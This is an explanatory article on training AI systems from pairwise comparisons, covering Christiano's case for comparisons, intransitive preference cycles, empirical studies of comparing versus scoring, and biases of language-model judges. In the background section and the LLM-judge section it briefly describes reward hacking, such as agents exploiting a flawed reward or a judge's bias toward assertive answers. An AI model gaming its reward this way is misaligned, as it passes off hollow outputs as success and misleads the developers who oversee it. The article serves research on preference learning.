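# Training agents from pairwise comparisons, and what happens when the comparisons are inconsistent

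## Background: comparing outcomes instead of scoring them

Training from pairwise comparisons means training an artificial intelligence (AI) system using only judgements about which of two outcomes is better. A person, or another AI system standing in for one, picks the better of two answers to the same question, or of two clips of a robot moving. An algorithm then adjusts the system to produce more outcomes like the ones picked. Developers use such comparisons to refine large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The alternative is to grade each outcome by itself. Comparisons are often easier to give than grades, but unlike grades, they can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

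### Policies and rewards

Both methods are forms of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a signal of success. The system being trained, called the agent, follows a policy. This is a rule, usually a neural network, that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the user's question and an action is a complete answer. In the standard set-up, the agent samples an action from these probabilities and receives a number called the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy slightly to make actions with unusually high rewards more likely and actions with low rewards less likely. Repeating this many times increases the expected reward E[R(a)], which is the average of the reward R(a) over actions a drawn from the policy.

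All of this assumes that R is given. In chess, a programmer can fully specify what the agent should achieve by assigning 1 to a win, 0 to a draw and −1 to a loss. Nobody has a formula like that for a good summary of a news article. Suppose a programmer rewards a summary for every important word it shares with the article. A bare list of important words would then get the maximum reward, and training that is good at raising the reward will eventually produce such a list. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gets a higher reward by exploiting an error in the reward function instead of doing the task.

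In *Learning from human preferences*, Amodei, Christiano and Ray (2017) wanted to stop people writing goal functions because a simple stand-in for a complex goal, or a slightly wrong version of the goal, can produce undesirable and even dangerous behaviour. Human judgement is the natural replacement. In their survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) define the field as replacing an engineered reward function with feedback from people. This leaves open whether to ask people to give an outcome a mark between 0 and 1 or to say which of two outcomes is better.

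### Christiano's case for comparisons

In *Optimizing with comparisons*, a short post on his blog about controlling AI systems, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued for comparing outcomes instead of scoring them. He also asked what happens to such training when the comparisons are inconsistent.

Imagining himself as the rater, Christiano writes that giving an action a mark between 0 and 1 "feels really hard" because he often has no absolute sense of how good an option is. His impression depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. A clumsy but grammatical paragraph seems impressive if the system was producing gibberish the day before, and poor if it usually writes well. To keep the marks consistent as the system improves, a rater has to hold the whole scale in mind, including the part the system hasn't reached yet, whereas choosing the better of two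 paragraphs doesn't require a scale.

His other reason is that marks used for training must be both sensitive and extremely consistent, and these demands conflict. If two answers of slightly different quality get the same mark, the agent has no incentive to make the small improvement. But a small difference in marks is informative only if the rater's mood and memory shift the marks by less than that difference. Suppose two answers have true quality 0.70 and 0.72, and the rater's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The better answer then gets the higher mark only about 56% of the time.

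Christiano thinks a direct comparison avoids much of this noise, but whether it does depends on how the rater compares. If she puts the answers side by side and looks for differences, whatever they have in common cancels out, along with her errors about it. If she silently scores each answer and subtracts, the comparison is as noisy as the scores.

Christiano considers two ways to keep absolute marks. In the first, an evaluator with unlimited time could enumerate the possible actions and inspect the agent closely enough to know what it can do, which would give each mark a fixed meaning. He doesn't object to this in principle, but no existing evaluation process could do it. In the second, a critic could answer each proposed action with a counterproposal, and the rater could adjust the mark accordingly. He had proposed this scheme earlier, and he regards plain comparison as a simpler and cleaner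 version of it, because one learning system can supply both proposals and neither has to come after the other.

He considered the most important application to be learning a function that predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer, then training an agent on the predictions. He expected comparisons to have the greatest advantage over scores early in training, when all the outputs are bad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) soon applied the idea, and reported teaching agents new behaviours from about an hour of human feedback in cases where it was unclear how to write a suitable reward by hand.

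Christiano most likely wrote *Optimizing with comparisons* in 2015, and almost certainly no later than the first weeks of 2016. The surviving copy is undated, but it is one of 41 copied posts, and he last edited their index page, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, on 2 February 2016. A bibliography from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit whose grant supported the blog, dates several of the other copied posts to 2015, including *Scalable AI control*. It also lists five of his posts from 2016, including *Capability amplification*, none of which is among the copied posts.

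### The comparison function

Christiano writes a comparison as a function C(a, b) that takes two outcomes and returns a number between −1 and 1. A positive number means that a is better, a negative number means that b is, and 0 is a tie. He also assumes that

C(a, b) = −C(b, a).

Mathematicians call this antisymmetry. Swapping the two outcomes flips the sign of C but keeps its size, so if a is ahead of b by 0.2, then b is behind a by 0.2. Antisymmetry also implies that C(a, a) = 0, which means an outcome always ties with itself.

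Real judges break this rule. A language model asked to compare two answers may, for instance, lean towards whichever answer it reads first. Suppose that such a judge gives C(a, b) = 0.5 when a comes first, and C(b, a) = 0.1 when b comes first. Each answer has apparently beaten the other. The repair is to ask in both orders and average the results from a's point of view:

C′(a, b) = ½ [C(a, b) − C(b, a)] = ½ (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.2.

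The new function C′ is antisymmetric even if the original was not, but computing it takes two judgements per pair. The raw numbers in the example match a judge who puts a ahead by 0.2 and adds 0.3 to whichever answer comes first, and averaging removes that bonus exactly. Averaging does not remove a bias toward long answers, for example, because that bias follows the answer when the order is swapped.

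C is often calculated by counting wins. If a judge, or a crowd of judges, prefers a to b with probability P, C can be the probability that a wins minus the probability that b wins, which is C = 2P − 1 when there are no ties. An even split gives 0, an 80% win rate gives 0.6 and a certain win gives 1. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) puts these differences into a table with one row and one column per option. Because C is antisymmetric, entries mirrored across the diagonal are equal in size and opposite in sign.

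A number like 0.6 is ambiguous. It could mean that judges pick *a* four times out of five, or that they pick it every time and think it moderately better. Win rates show only how often judges pick *a*. Christiano's definition allows for strength of preference, but he suspects that reviewers would find it easiest to answer with just 1 or −1, and he is happy to discard the strengths for most of the uses he has in mind.

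### When the comparisons run in a circle

Say that a beats b when C(a, b) is above 0, or equivalently when a wins more than half the time. Comparisons are transitive if, whenever a beats b and b beats c, a also beats c. If comparisons are transitive and there are no ties, the options can be ranked from best to worst, and the goal of training is clear. Comparisons are intransitive when they contain a cycle, a sequence of options in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. Rock-paper-scissors is the familiar case. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) uses it as an example of a game whose rules specify the cycle in advance.

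Nobody has to write a cycle into the rules for one to appear. Take three answers to the same question, A, B and C, and ten judges, each with a perfectly orderly ranking. Four of them rank A first, then B, then C. Another four rank C first, then A, then B. The last two rank B first, then C, then A. Now count. Eight of the ten prefer A to B, six prefer B to C, and six prefer C to A. So A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. In terms of the comparison function (where the letter C unfortunately does double duty, as the function outside the brackets and as the third answer inside them), C(A, B) = 0.6, C(B, C) = 0.2 and C(C, A) = 0.2. Each entry in the table is the result for the answer in the row against the answer in the column:

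| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| B | −0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

Combined preferences can form a cycle even when each judge's own preferences are consistent. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* gives this as a reason why a population's combined preferences may not produce a single winner. This matters for AI training because developers typically pool the choices of many people.

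No set of grades can reproduce the table. If each answer had a value V, and each comparison were the difference between two values, then C(A, B) + C(B, C) + C(C, A) would equal [V(A) − V(B)] + [V(B) − V(C)] + [V(C) − V(A)], which is 0 for any values. In the example the sum is 1. Grades can't even reproduce which answer wins each comparison, because that would require V(A) > V(B), V(B) > V(C), and V(C) > V(A), which is impossible.

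### Christiano's recipe, and its condition

Christiano proposes treating C as the payoff of a two-player game, letting the policy play both sides, and training it with methods that already work for such games. Ordinary reward training is a special case. Suppose the comparisons are differences in value, C(a, b) = V(a) − V(b), and the opponent's action b is sampled from the current policy. The average payoff for choosing a is then V(a) minus the average of V(b). The second term does not depend on a, so the agent does well by choosing actions with a high V.

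When the comparisons form a cycle, there is no V to maximise. Christiano says training still has a target, the minimax equilibrium of the game, which is a policy that no other policy beats on average. In the example, this policy must choose randomly among the answers, because a policy that always gave A would lose to one that always gave C, and always giving B or C would also lose to another policy. He calls this equilibrium "really the only possibly-sensible solution" if we only have comparisons, but adds that even it may not be sensible.

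His claim that the training procedures lead to the equilibrium has a condition in brackets, "if they converge", which he does not return to. The condition matters because a policy might drift from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, improving against its recent self at every step and never settling. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, on preferences and preference data, similarly cautions that RLHF in general adopted reinforcement learning's optimisers without their convergence guarantees.

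### Older work on comparisons

Christiano's work joined several older lines of research. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled how people compare two stimuli, assuming that the impression each one makes varies from one occasion to the next. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the model that most language-model training still uses, in which the probability that a beats b is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the difference between their scores. Both models place the options on a single scale, which rules out cycles. Statisticians have used models of paired comparison to predict sports results and to test whether betting markets are efficient, and *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) is a recent attempt to remove the single-scale assumption. Voting theorists have dealt with cycles since the Marquis de Condorcet described them in majority votes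 in 1785. They also used the game before Christiano did. *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (2013) describes a "tournament game", with a payoff of 1 for naming the option that wins the comparison and −1 for naming the one that loses, and traces its use as a model of majority voting and of competition between two parties. Computer scientists had been studying a related problem, "dueling bandits", since about 2009. In it, a program repeatedly picks two options, learns only which of them won, and has to find good options without spending too many rounds on bad ones.

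Most of the ideas in the post therefore have some precedent. But Christiano proposed the game as a general recipe for training capable AI agents on human judgement, which raises three questions that the older work had no particular reason to answer. The first is how to train a policy, perhaps a neural network with billions of parameters, on comparisons alone. The second is how cycles affect both the target of training and the chance of ever reaching it. The third is whether replacing grades with comparisons cures the unreliability that made rewards a problem in the first place, or only changes its form. A judge who compares can be biased, careless or easy to fool, just as a judge who grades can.

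## Deciding whether to compare or to score, and collecting the comparisons

Christiano's case for comparisons rested largely on how hard it felt to give scores. Experiments, some older than his post, have tested whether comparisons produce better data than scores. The results depend on who is judging, what they are judging and how many judgements the budget allows.

### What a comparison cancels and what it loses

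A simple model of a rater's score for an outcome a is

S(a) = q(a) + h + e,

where q(a) is the quality of a, h is the rater's habit of marking high or low, and e is a random error. Suppose Ann marks everything one point higher than Ben. If Ann scores a and Ben scores b, then b has to be more than a point better to come out ahead. If Ann judges both, h appears in both scores and subtracts out. Drift cancels too. Ann may grow stricter over an afternoon, but she is equally strict towards two outcomes that she sees side by side.

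These habits differ a lot, even among experts. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 specialists to rate Chinese paintings from 1 to 5, with reference paintings to show what each mark meant. The specialists' average marks ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their marks at the two ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. They worked in three groups that saw different paintings, which may explain some of the spread. One person's marks also vary. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores each annotator gave to similar prompts in two widely used datasets, and found that gaps of 15 points or more were routine.

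A comparison answered "a" or "b" carries at most one bit of information, whereas a score on a scale with 100 levels can carry up to log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Comparisons also have no zero point. Adding ten to the quality of every outcome leaves every comparison unchanged, so no number of comparisons can show whether all the outcomes are terrible.

If people compared two things by scoring each one and subtracting, scores would have to be at least as good as comparisons. Anyone who had the scores could sort them to get the comparisons, and a theorem called the data processing inequality implies that sorting can't add information.

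### When comparisons give smaller errors

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested that assumption with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small jobs for pay. Each task went to 100 workers. The researchers randomly assigned each worker either to give a number for every item or to see the items in pairs and pick the one with the larger number. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both sets.

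| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
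| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

The taglines and search results have no correct answers, so the "errors" for those two tasks are disagreements between workers. Comparing did better than scoring in every row. The gap is largest for distances, where the workers' numbers ordered the pairs barely better than chance. People evidently don't compare items by scoring each one and subtracting, so the argument that assumes they do fails. The times are less impressive than they look, because workers who saw the items in pairs probably gave about half as many answers.

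Fewer errors per answer are not enough, since each answer also carries less information. Shah and colleagues therefore asked which method gives better final estimates from n judgements of d items. Let σ_c be the standard deviation of the noise in a score and σ_o that of the noise in a comparison. They measured the average squared error per item that the best possible estimator would make in the worst case. For scores it is

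d σ_c² / n,

which is the variance of an average of n/d scores. For comparisons they used Thurstone's model, spread the judgements evenly over all pairs, and assumed that every quality lies between −B and B. The error then lies between

0.0008 κ · d σ_o² / n  and  (5/κ²) · d σ_o² / n,

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) · [1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)] and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The factor d/n appears everywhere and drops out. Once there is enough data for the theorem to apply, collecting more doesn't change which method wins. Only the noise matters.

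The bounds are loose, however. κ is never more than ¼, so scores must be at least nine times as noisy as comparisons before the bounds guarantee that comparisons do better. For the bounds to guarantee that scores do better, comparisons must be at least 70 times as noisy as scores. κ also shrinks towards zero when the qualities are far apart relative to the noise, because a judge who picks the better item every time gives no information about how much better it is. Shah and colleagues advise trying both methods on a few items with known answers and measuring the noise.

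They then ran three tasks of their own. For each task, they drew five workers at random from each group, estimated every item's value, and repeated this 100 times. The squared error for distances was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores, and for piano notes it was 0.444 with comparisons and 0.508 with scores. For spelling mistakes, comparisons were slightly worse, at 0.358 against 0.350. But comparisons put the items in a better order in all three tasks, so the case for comparing is stronger when you need a ranking than when you need values.

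### People judging the same items both ways

Zhao and colleagues had the same specialists rate and compare the same 150 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Agreement among the specialists, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings built from ratings. Agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. One weakness is that everyone rated the paintings first and compared them after a two-day break, by which time they already knew the paintings.

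Comparing took about 108 hours in total and rating took about 7. A pair took roughly as long to judge as a single painting, but each specialist judged 612 pairs and only 50 paintings. A ranking from one specialist's comparisons took about 7 hours of work and had a correlation of 0.860 with the ranking from all five specialists' comparisons. Ratings from three specialists took about an hour and a half in total and had a correlation of 0.910 with the full panel's ratings. Comparisons gave the steadier ranking per specialist, but ratings probably gave the steadier ranking per hour of work.

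The evidence for comparisons is weaker in translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same professional translators evaluate translations in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and picking the better of two. Agreement was as follows, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

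| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, picking the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Picking the better translation raised agreement only slightly, though Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. Most of the benefit came from letting translators see both translations while they marked errors. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it consistently 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 67.5% if they saw them together.

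Evidence on whether comparing is faster than scoring is mixed. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which a comparison of two paintings took 10.7 seconds on average and a rating took 27.3. However, people agreed less on the comparisons than on the ratings, and the results include only five people's answers. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found no significant time advantage for comparing among eight raters, although they described it as more natural. Each judgement took about ten seconds, much of it spent reading the captions. Comparing two long chatbot answers means reading both, so for language models, comparing is likely to save little time or even take longer than scoring.

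The two methods can also give different results about which answer is better. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot answers and found that they conflicted for about 59% of pairs when people judged and 58% when the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo did. In most of these conflicts, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The methods produced opposite winners for only 14% of pairs with human judges and 9% with the model.

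The choice between ratings and comparisons affected how much training seemed to help. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model (a learned function that scores single answers) on ratings and another on comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people evaluated the results by comparing, the comparison-trained version improved on the original system by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained version by 5.3. When people evaluated by rating, the comparison-trained version gained 4.3 points and the rating-trained version 5.0. A developer who both trains and tests with comparisons may therefore overestimate how much the comparison training helped. *FairJudge* (2026) trains an AI judge to be more consistent by rewarding it when its scores and comparisons of the same answers agree.

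Another option is to collect both ratings and comparisons. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) put the two on one scale by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality. They found that, on a fixed budget, a mixture can work better than either kind alone when the order of the best items matters most. Cheap ratings identify the good items, and comparisons then separate the many that share the top mark. They tested the model on synthetic data, so it is not yet clear how large the gain would be with real raters.

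### "Pairwise or Pointwise?": when the judge is a language model

Developers increasingly use language models as judges. For these judges, the strongest evidence against comparisons comes from *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025). The study tested whether judges change their verdicts in response to three irrelevant features: an assertive tone, wordy and complicated language, and flattery or excessive politeness. The judges were four open models, two small and two large, from the LLaMA and Qwen families. Each judge saw every pair in both orders and gave scores from 1 to 7.

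In the main test, the researchers took existing answers to questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation tasks, and recorded which answer in each pair a judge preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to add one of the features, with instructions not to change the facts or correct any mistakes. The verdict counted as flipped if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer. Averaged over the judges, comparisons flipped about 35% of the time for each of the three features, and scores flipped 9% to 10% of the time.

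A second test used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program can check, such as "exactly three paragraphs". The researchers made pairs of answers that followed all the rules equally well and told the judges to consider only the rules, so the right verdict was a tie.

| Judge | Comparisons that flipped | Scores that flipped | Equal answers: comparison tied | Equal answers: same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
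| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% | 2.4% | 84.6% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% | 3.2% | 93.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% | 6.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% | 7.3% | 88.0% |

A third test suggests that scores can register real differences between answers and still resist flipping. Tripathi and colleagues paired an answer that followed all the rules with one that broke one, two or three of them, and made the bad answer assertive. The two large judges still scored the good answer higher about as often as before, but in comparisons they picked it much less often, especially when the bad answer broke only one or two rules. The researchers also made the answers of three low-ranked chatbots more assertive, and the chatbots climbed sharply in a ranking based on comparisons. An agent trained on such comparisons could hack its reward by exploiting the same weakness.

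In their appendix, they measured intransitivity by having two LLaMA 3 models judge answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. They counted each case in which a judge preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C.

| Judge | Judging overall quality | Judging instruction-following |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 10.8% | 8.5% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 7.6% | 6.0% |

A tie between A and C also counts under this definition, so the rate of true cycles may be lower. One judge's scores can't produce a cycle.

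All the judges in the study date from 2024, and Tripathi and colleagues left out GPT models. A flip on MT-Bench isn't always a mistake, since tone can be part of what makes an open-ended answer good. But *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of AI judges of speech, found a similar effect. One judge's scores hardly changed when the researchers added a second of silence to each end of a clip, but in comparisons its preference for the padded clip fell to 0.069. Comparing makes a judge more sensitive to differences, including those that shouldn't count.

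That sensitivity helps when the differences are real. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 ordered pairs the same way as human ratings 70.1% of the time when comparing and 68.3% when scoring, with a similar gain for Gemini-3.5-Flash. Weaker models may not benefit. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that GPT-4o did better by comparing (90.5% against 88.0% on one benchmark), while smaller models often did better by scoring. In *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (2026), scoring candidates separately stayed competitive across five benchmarks for a two-billion-parameter model. Comparing suits a capable judge and answers that differ mainly in substance. Scoring is safer if the system in training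 can easily learn a style that the judge is biased towards.

### Which pairs to show, in what order and to how many judges

A group of k outputs has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so 8 outputs have 28 pairs. Showing each pair in both orders takes 56 judgements with one judge and 280 with five. Scoring each of the 8 outputs once takes 8 judgements. Doubling the group to 16 outputs gives 120 pairs, which take one judge 240 judgements in both orders, more than four times as many as for 8 outputs.

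Skipping pairs saves money if the comparisons still connect all the outputs. Seven comparisons are enough to link 8 outputs in a chain, but errors add up along it. Shah and colleagues bounded the total squared error for different layouts, with d outputs and n comparisons. Their bound grows as d³/n when the outputs form two halves with many comparisons within each but only one pair linking them. It grows as d²/n, the same rate as when judges see every pair, if a few comparisons per output link the whole set evenly. Zhao and colleagues used half of all possible pairs, after a trial with an AI judge in which half the pairs gave almost the same ranking as the full set (a correlation of 0.986). Some training methods save more by running a tournament. All such savings assume that the missing results follow from the ones collected, which isn't true when there are cycles, and a chain can't reveal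 whether there are any.

A judge can strongly favour whichever answer it sees first. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) measured an average advantage of 8.6 percentage points for the answer shown first, and up to 25 points for some systems. The average bias was 1.23 times the typical difference the evaluation was meant to detect. Adding more judges with the same bias doesn't reduce this bias, but averaging over both orders does. Bansal and colleagues paid about $600 for 46,500 comparisons from GPT-3.5-Turbo in both orders and $150 for 24,600 ratings, so each comparison cost roughly twice as much as a rating.

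*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends declaring a tie or sending the pair to a person, rather than averaging the two answers, when the winner changes with the order. This is easy to apply but discards information. For the judge in the background section whose two answers conflicted, it would record a tie, whereas averaging recovered a small lead. With several human judges, choosing the order at random for each judge averages out the bias without any extra judgements.

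Using more judges per pair reduces random error. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that the average vote of m annotators is an unbiased estimate of the population's preference, with a variance that falls as 1/m, so halving the typical error takes four times as many judges. If 60% of people prefer a to b, the majority of five random judges will favour b 32% of the time, and the majority of 25 will do so about 15% of the time. These errors can create a false cycle or hide a real one. A developer who is confident that a single ranking exists can spread the budget over many pairs with one judge each, because each comparison also helps to rank items outside that pair. Detecting cycles requires repeated votes on the same pair.

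Judges also differ in quality. Zhao and colleagues included 30 repeated pairs in each specialist's work and found that the specialists gave the same answer between 78% and 93% of the time. Repeats like these add about 5% to the work and reveal careless judges. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) also estimates each annotator's reliability and infers a hidden true preference for each pair. This protects against carelessness, but it can misclassify a minority with different tastes as bad judges.

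### What to let the judge answer

Forbidding ties guarantees a usable answer for every pair, but when two outputs are equally good, it forces the judge to guess or to choose based on something irrelevant. Allowing ties avoids this but loses data. In Bansal and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5-Turbo called 47% of pairs equal, and their method of training a reward model had to drop those pairs. Judges also differ in how often they call ties. The specialists in Zhao and colleagues' study did so on anywhere from 0% to 26% of pairs, and those who did so more often tended to agree less with the group. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech, raters could choose "both good" or "both bad", which gives some of the information about absolute quality that a plain comparison lacks. They had to make an overall choice before they saw six more specific questions, so that they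 couldn't adjust that choice to fit their reasons.

Recording the strength of a preference matters when a small majority has a mild preference and the minority has a strong one. Suppose six of ten judges find a slightly better than b, worth 0.1 each, and four find a dangerous, worth −1 each. Counting wins favours a, since C(a, b) = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, but averaging the strengths favours b, since 0.06 − 0.4 = −0.34. Recording strength also brings back personal scales, since one judge's "much better" is another's "slightly better". Language models can provide something close to strength with little extra computation, because they assign a probability to each possible verdict. Wang and colleagues found that in 92 of 120 cases, averaging over these probabilities was more accurate than taking the most likely verdict. However, a probability may reflect the judge's confidence more than the size of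 the difference.

For a robot or a game-playing agent, the developer also has to decide how much behaviour to show the judge. A trajectory is the full sequence of situations and actions in one attempt. Comparing whole trajectories takes a long time, and each answer gives little indication of which actions, out of perhaps thousands, made the difference. In 2017 experiments, Christiano and his co-authors showed people clips one to two seconds long. Short clips are quick to judge and tie each judgement to a few actions, but they leave out later consequences. A chess sacrifice looks like a blunder if the clip ends before the player benefits from it. Two clips may also begin in different situations, so the judge may favour the agent that had the better starting position. Comparing whole trajectories from the same starting point prevents both errors, but people make far fewer judgements per hour.

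## Measuring how inconsistent the comparisons are

A cycle in the comparisons may come from a mistake that a second vote would correct, or from a lasting conflict that more data will not remove. To tell which, a developer needs to know how cycles arise as well as how often.

### Where cycles come from

The simplest source of inconsistency is noise. Suppose a judge's true order is A, B, C, but the answers are close, so she picks A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time, and A over C 69% of the time. If she judges each pair once, the chance of a cycle is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.31 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.69, or about 22%. If she judges each pair 25 times and we take the majority, the chance falls to about 4%.

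A judge who weighs several criteria can produce a cycle without any noise. Suppose she picks whichever answer is better on most of three criteria, and marks three answers like this, with 3 the best:

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a judge prefers whichever answer is better on at least two of three criteria. If A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity, her choices form a circle, and she will make the same choices if asked again. Experimenters use this pattern to try to provoke cycles. *Transitivity in health utility measurement* describes a test in which 98 economics students chose between options that differed in risk of immediate death, extra years of life and days of migraine per week. The researchers set the values so that anyone who chose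 whichever option was better on two of the three would choose in a circle.

The psychologist Amos Tversky described a subtler version in 1969. He offered people a series of gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps as the prize fell. The chances in neighbouring gambles looked almost the same, so people tended to take the bigger prize. When they compared the two ends of the series, the difference in chances was obvious and they took the better chance, so their choices formed a cycle. Tversky had chosen eight of eighteen volunteers for the main experiment because a first session suggested that they would behave this way, so his results show that such cycles can happen but give little idea of how common they are.

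Later researchers have disputed how common intransitive preferences are. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, object that the original study classified people using an index that was not based on a model of choice. They reclassified the same people using two established models that allow a person with consistent preferences to sometimes give different answers to the same question. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, citing work by Regenwetter and colleagues, describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce in both human and animal data.

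Majority preferences can form a circle even when every judge is consistent, as with the ten judges in the background section, but there is a limit to how strong the circle can be. Any ranking of three answers agrees with at most two of the three steps "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the win rates from consistent judges can't add up to more than 2. The ten judges' win rates add up to exactly 2 (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6). If each answer beat the next 70% of the time, the total would be 2.1, which no group of consistent judges could produce.

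The same limit applies to one person who wavers between several consistent orders. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* uses it to test people with damage to a region at the front of the brain. They compared all ten pairs of five items, up to 15 times per pair. With five or fewer options, any choices that stay within the limit for every triple could come from some mixture of consistent orders. The study found that these people changed their minds a lot but did not have circular preferences.

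Cycles can also come from random outcomes, even if everyone agrees about every comparison and nobody makes a mistake. Take three dice, each with three equally likely numbers:

- A: 2, 4, 9
- B: 1, 6, 8
- C: 3, 5, 7

Die A has the numbers 2, 4 and 9, die B has 1, 6 and 8, and die C has 3, 5 and 7. Each die averages 5, and the higher number wins. A beats B in 5 of the 9 possible pairs, because its 2 and 4 each beat only the 1 and its 9 beats all three numbers. B beats C in 5 of 9, because its 6 beats the 3 and the 5 and its 8 beats all three numbers. C beats A in 5 of 9, because its 3 beats the 2 and its 5 and 7 each beat the 2 and the 4. So A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

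A policy is like a die because it samples its answers at random. Three chatbots could therefore beat one another in a circle even if every answer had an exact quality that all judges could see. Ranking the chatbots by average quality would avoid the circle, but it requires scores.

An AI judge that scores answers separately can still produce cycles if its scores are probability distributions. Wang and colleagues tested several ways to compare two such distributions. One of them, the "probability of superiority", is the chance that a random draw from the first distribution is higher than one from the second, minus the chance that it is lower. The dice form a cycle under this rule. Comparing the averages can't produce a cycle, and with GPT-4o as the judge it was about as accurate (88.0% against 87.8% on the RewardBench benchmark).

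### Counting cyclic triples

The most common measure is the share of triples that form a cycle. Three comparisons with no ties have eight possible outcomes, and *Measurements of Rationality* lists the six that are consistent. The other two are cycles in opposite directions, so a judge who flips coins produces cycles in 25% of triples.

In a large set, 25% is also close to the worst possible result. When n is even, the number of cyclic triples among n answers can't exceed (n³ − 4n)/24, which is 20 of 56 triples (36%) for 8 answers and 21,320 of 82,160 (26%) for 80. Kendall's coefficient of consistence converts the count to a scale from 0, for this maximum, to 1, for no cycles. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) applied it to JEV, an AI system tested on political science data, after comparing 80 responses in every possible pair. It found 639 cyclic triples, or 0.8% of the total, for a coefficient of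 0.97.

Checking every group of three items is enough to detect longer cycles, provided judges have compared every pair and there are no ties. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if the results contain any cycle, they contain a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one. If neither A and C nor B and D have been compared, no group of three has a full set of results, so checking groups of three misses the cycle of four.

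Allowing ties also changes how often random verdicts are inconsistent. With wins, losses and ties, three comparisons can come out in 27 ways, 14 of them inconsistent, so a judge who picked verdicts at random would break transitivity 52% of the time. Some of these violations are reasonable. For example, a teacher may be unable to separate the best essay from the middle one, or the middle one from the worst, but still see that the best is better than the worst.

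When each pair is judged repeatedly, the win rates can be tested for consistency. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A also beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that, in the same case, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The noisy judge passes both tests, since 69% is more than 60%, and the ten judges fail both. A triple can fail only the strong test without forming a cycle. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 80% of the time, the strong test fails because 80% is less than 90%, but the order is still clearly A, B, C. In *JEV versus LLMs*, 98.4% of 11,841 triples passed the weak test and 80.2% passed the strong one, so the system was better at telling which response won than by how much.

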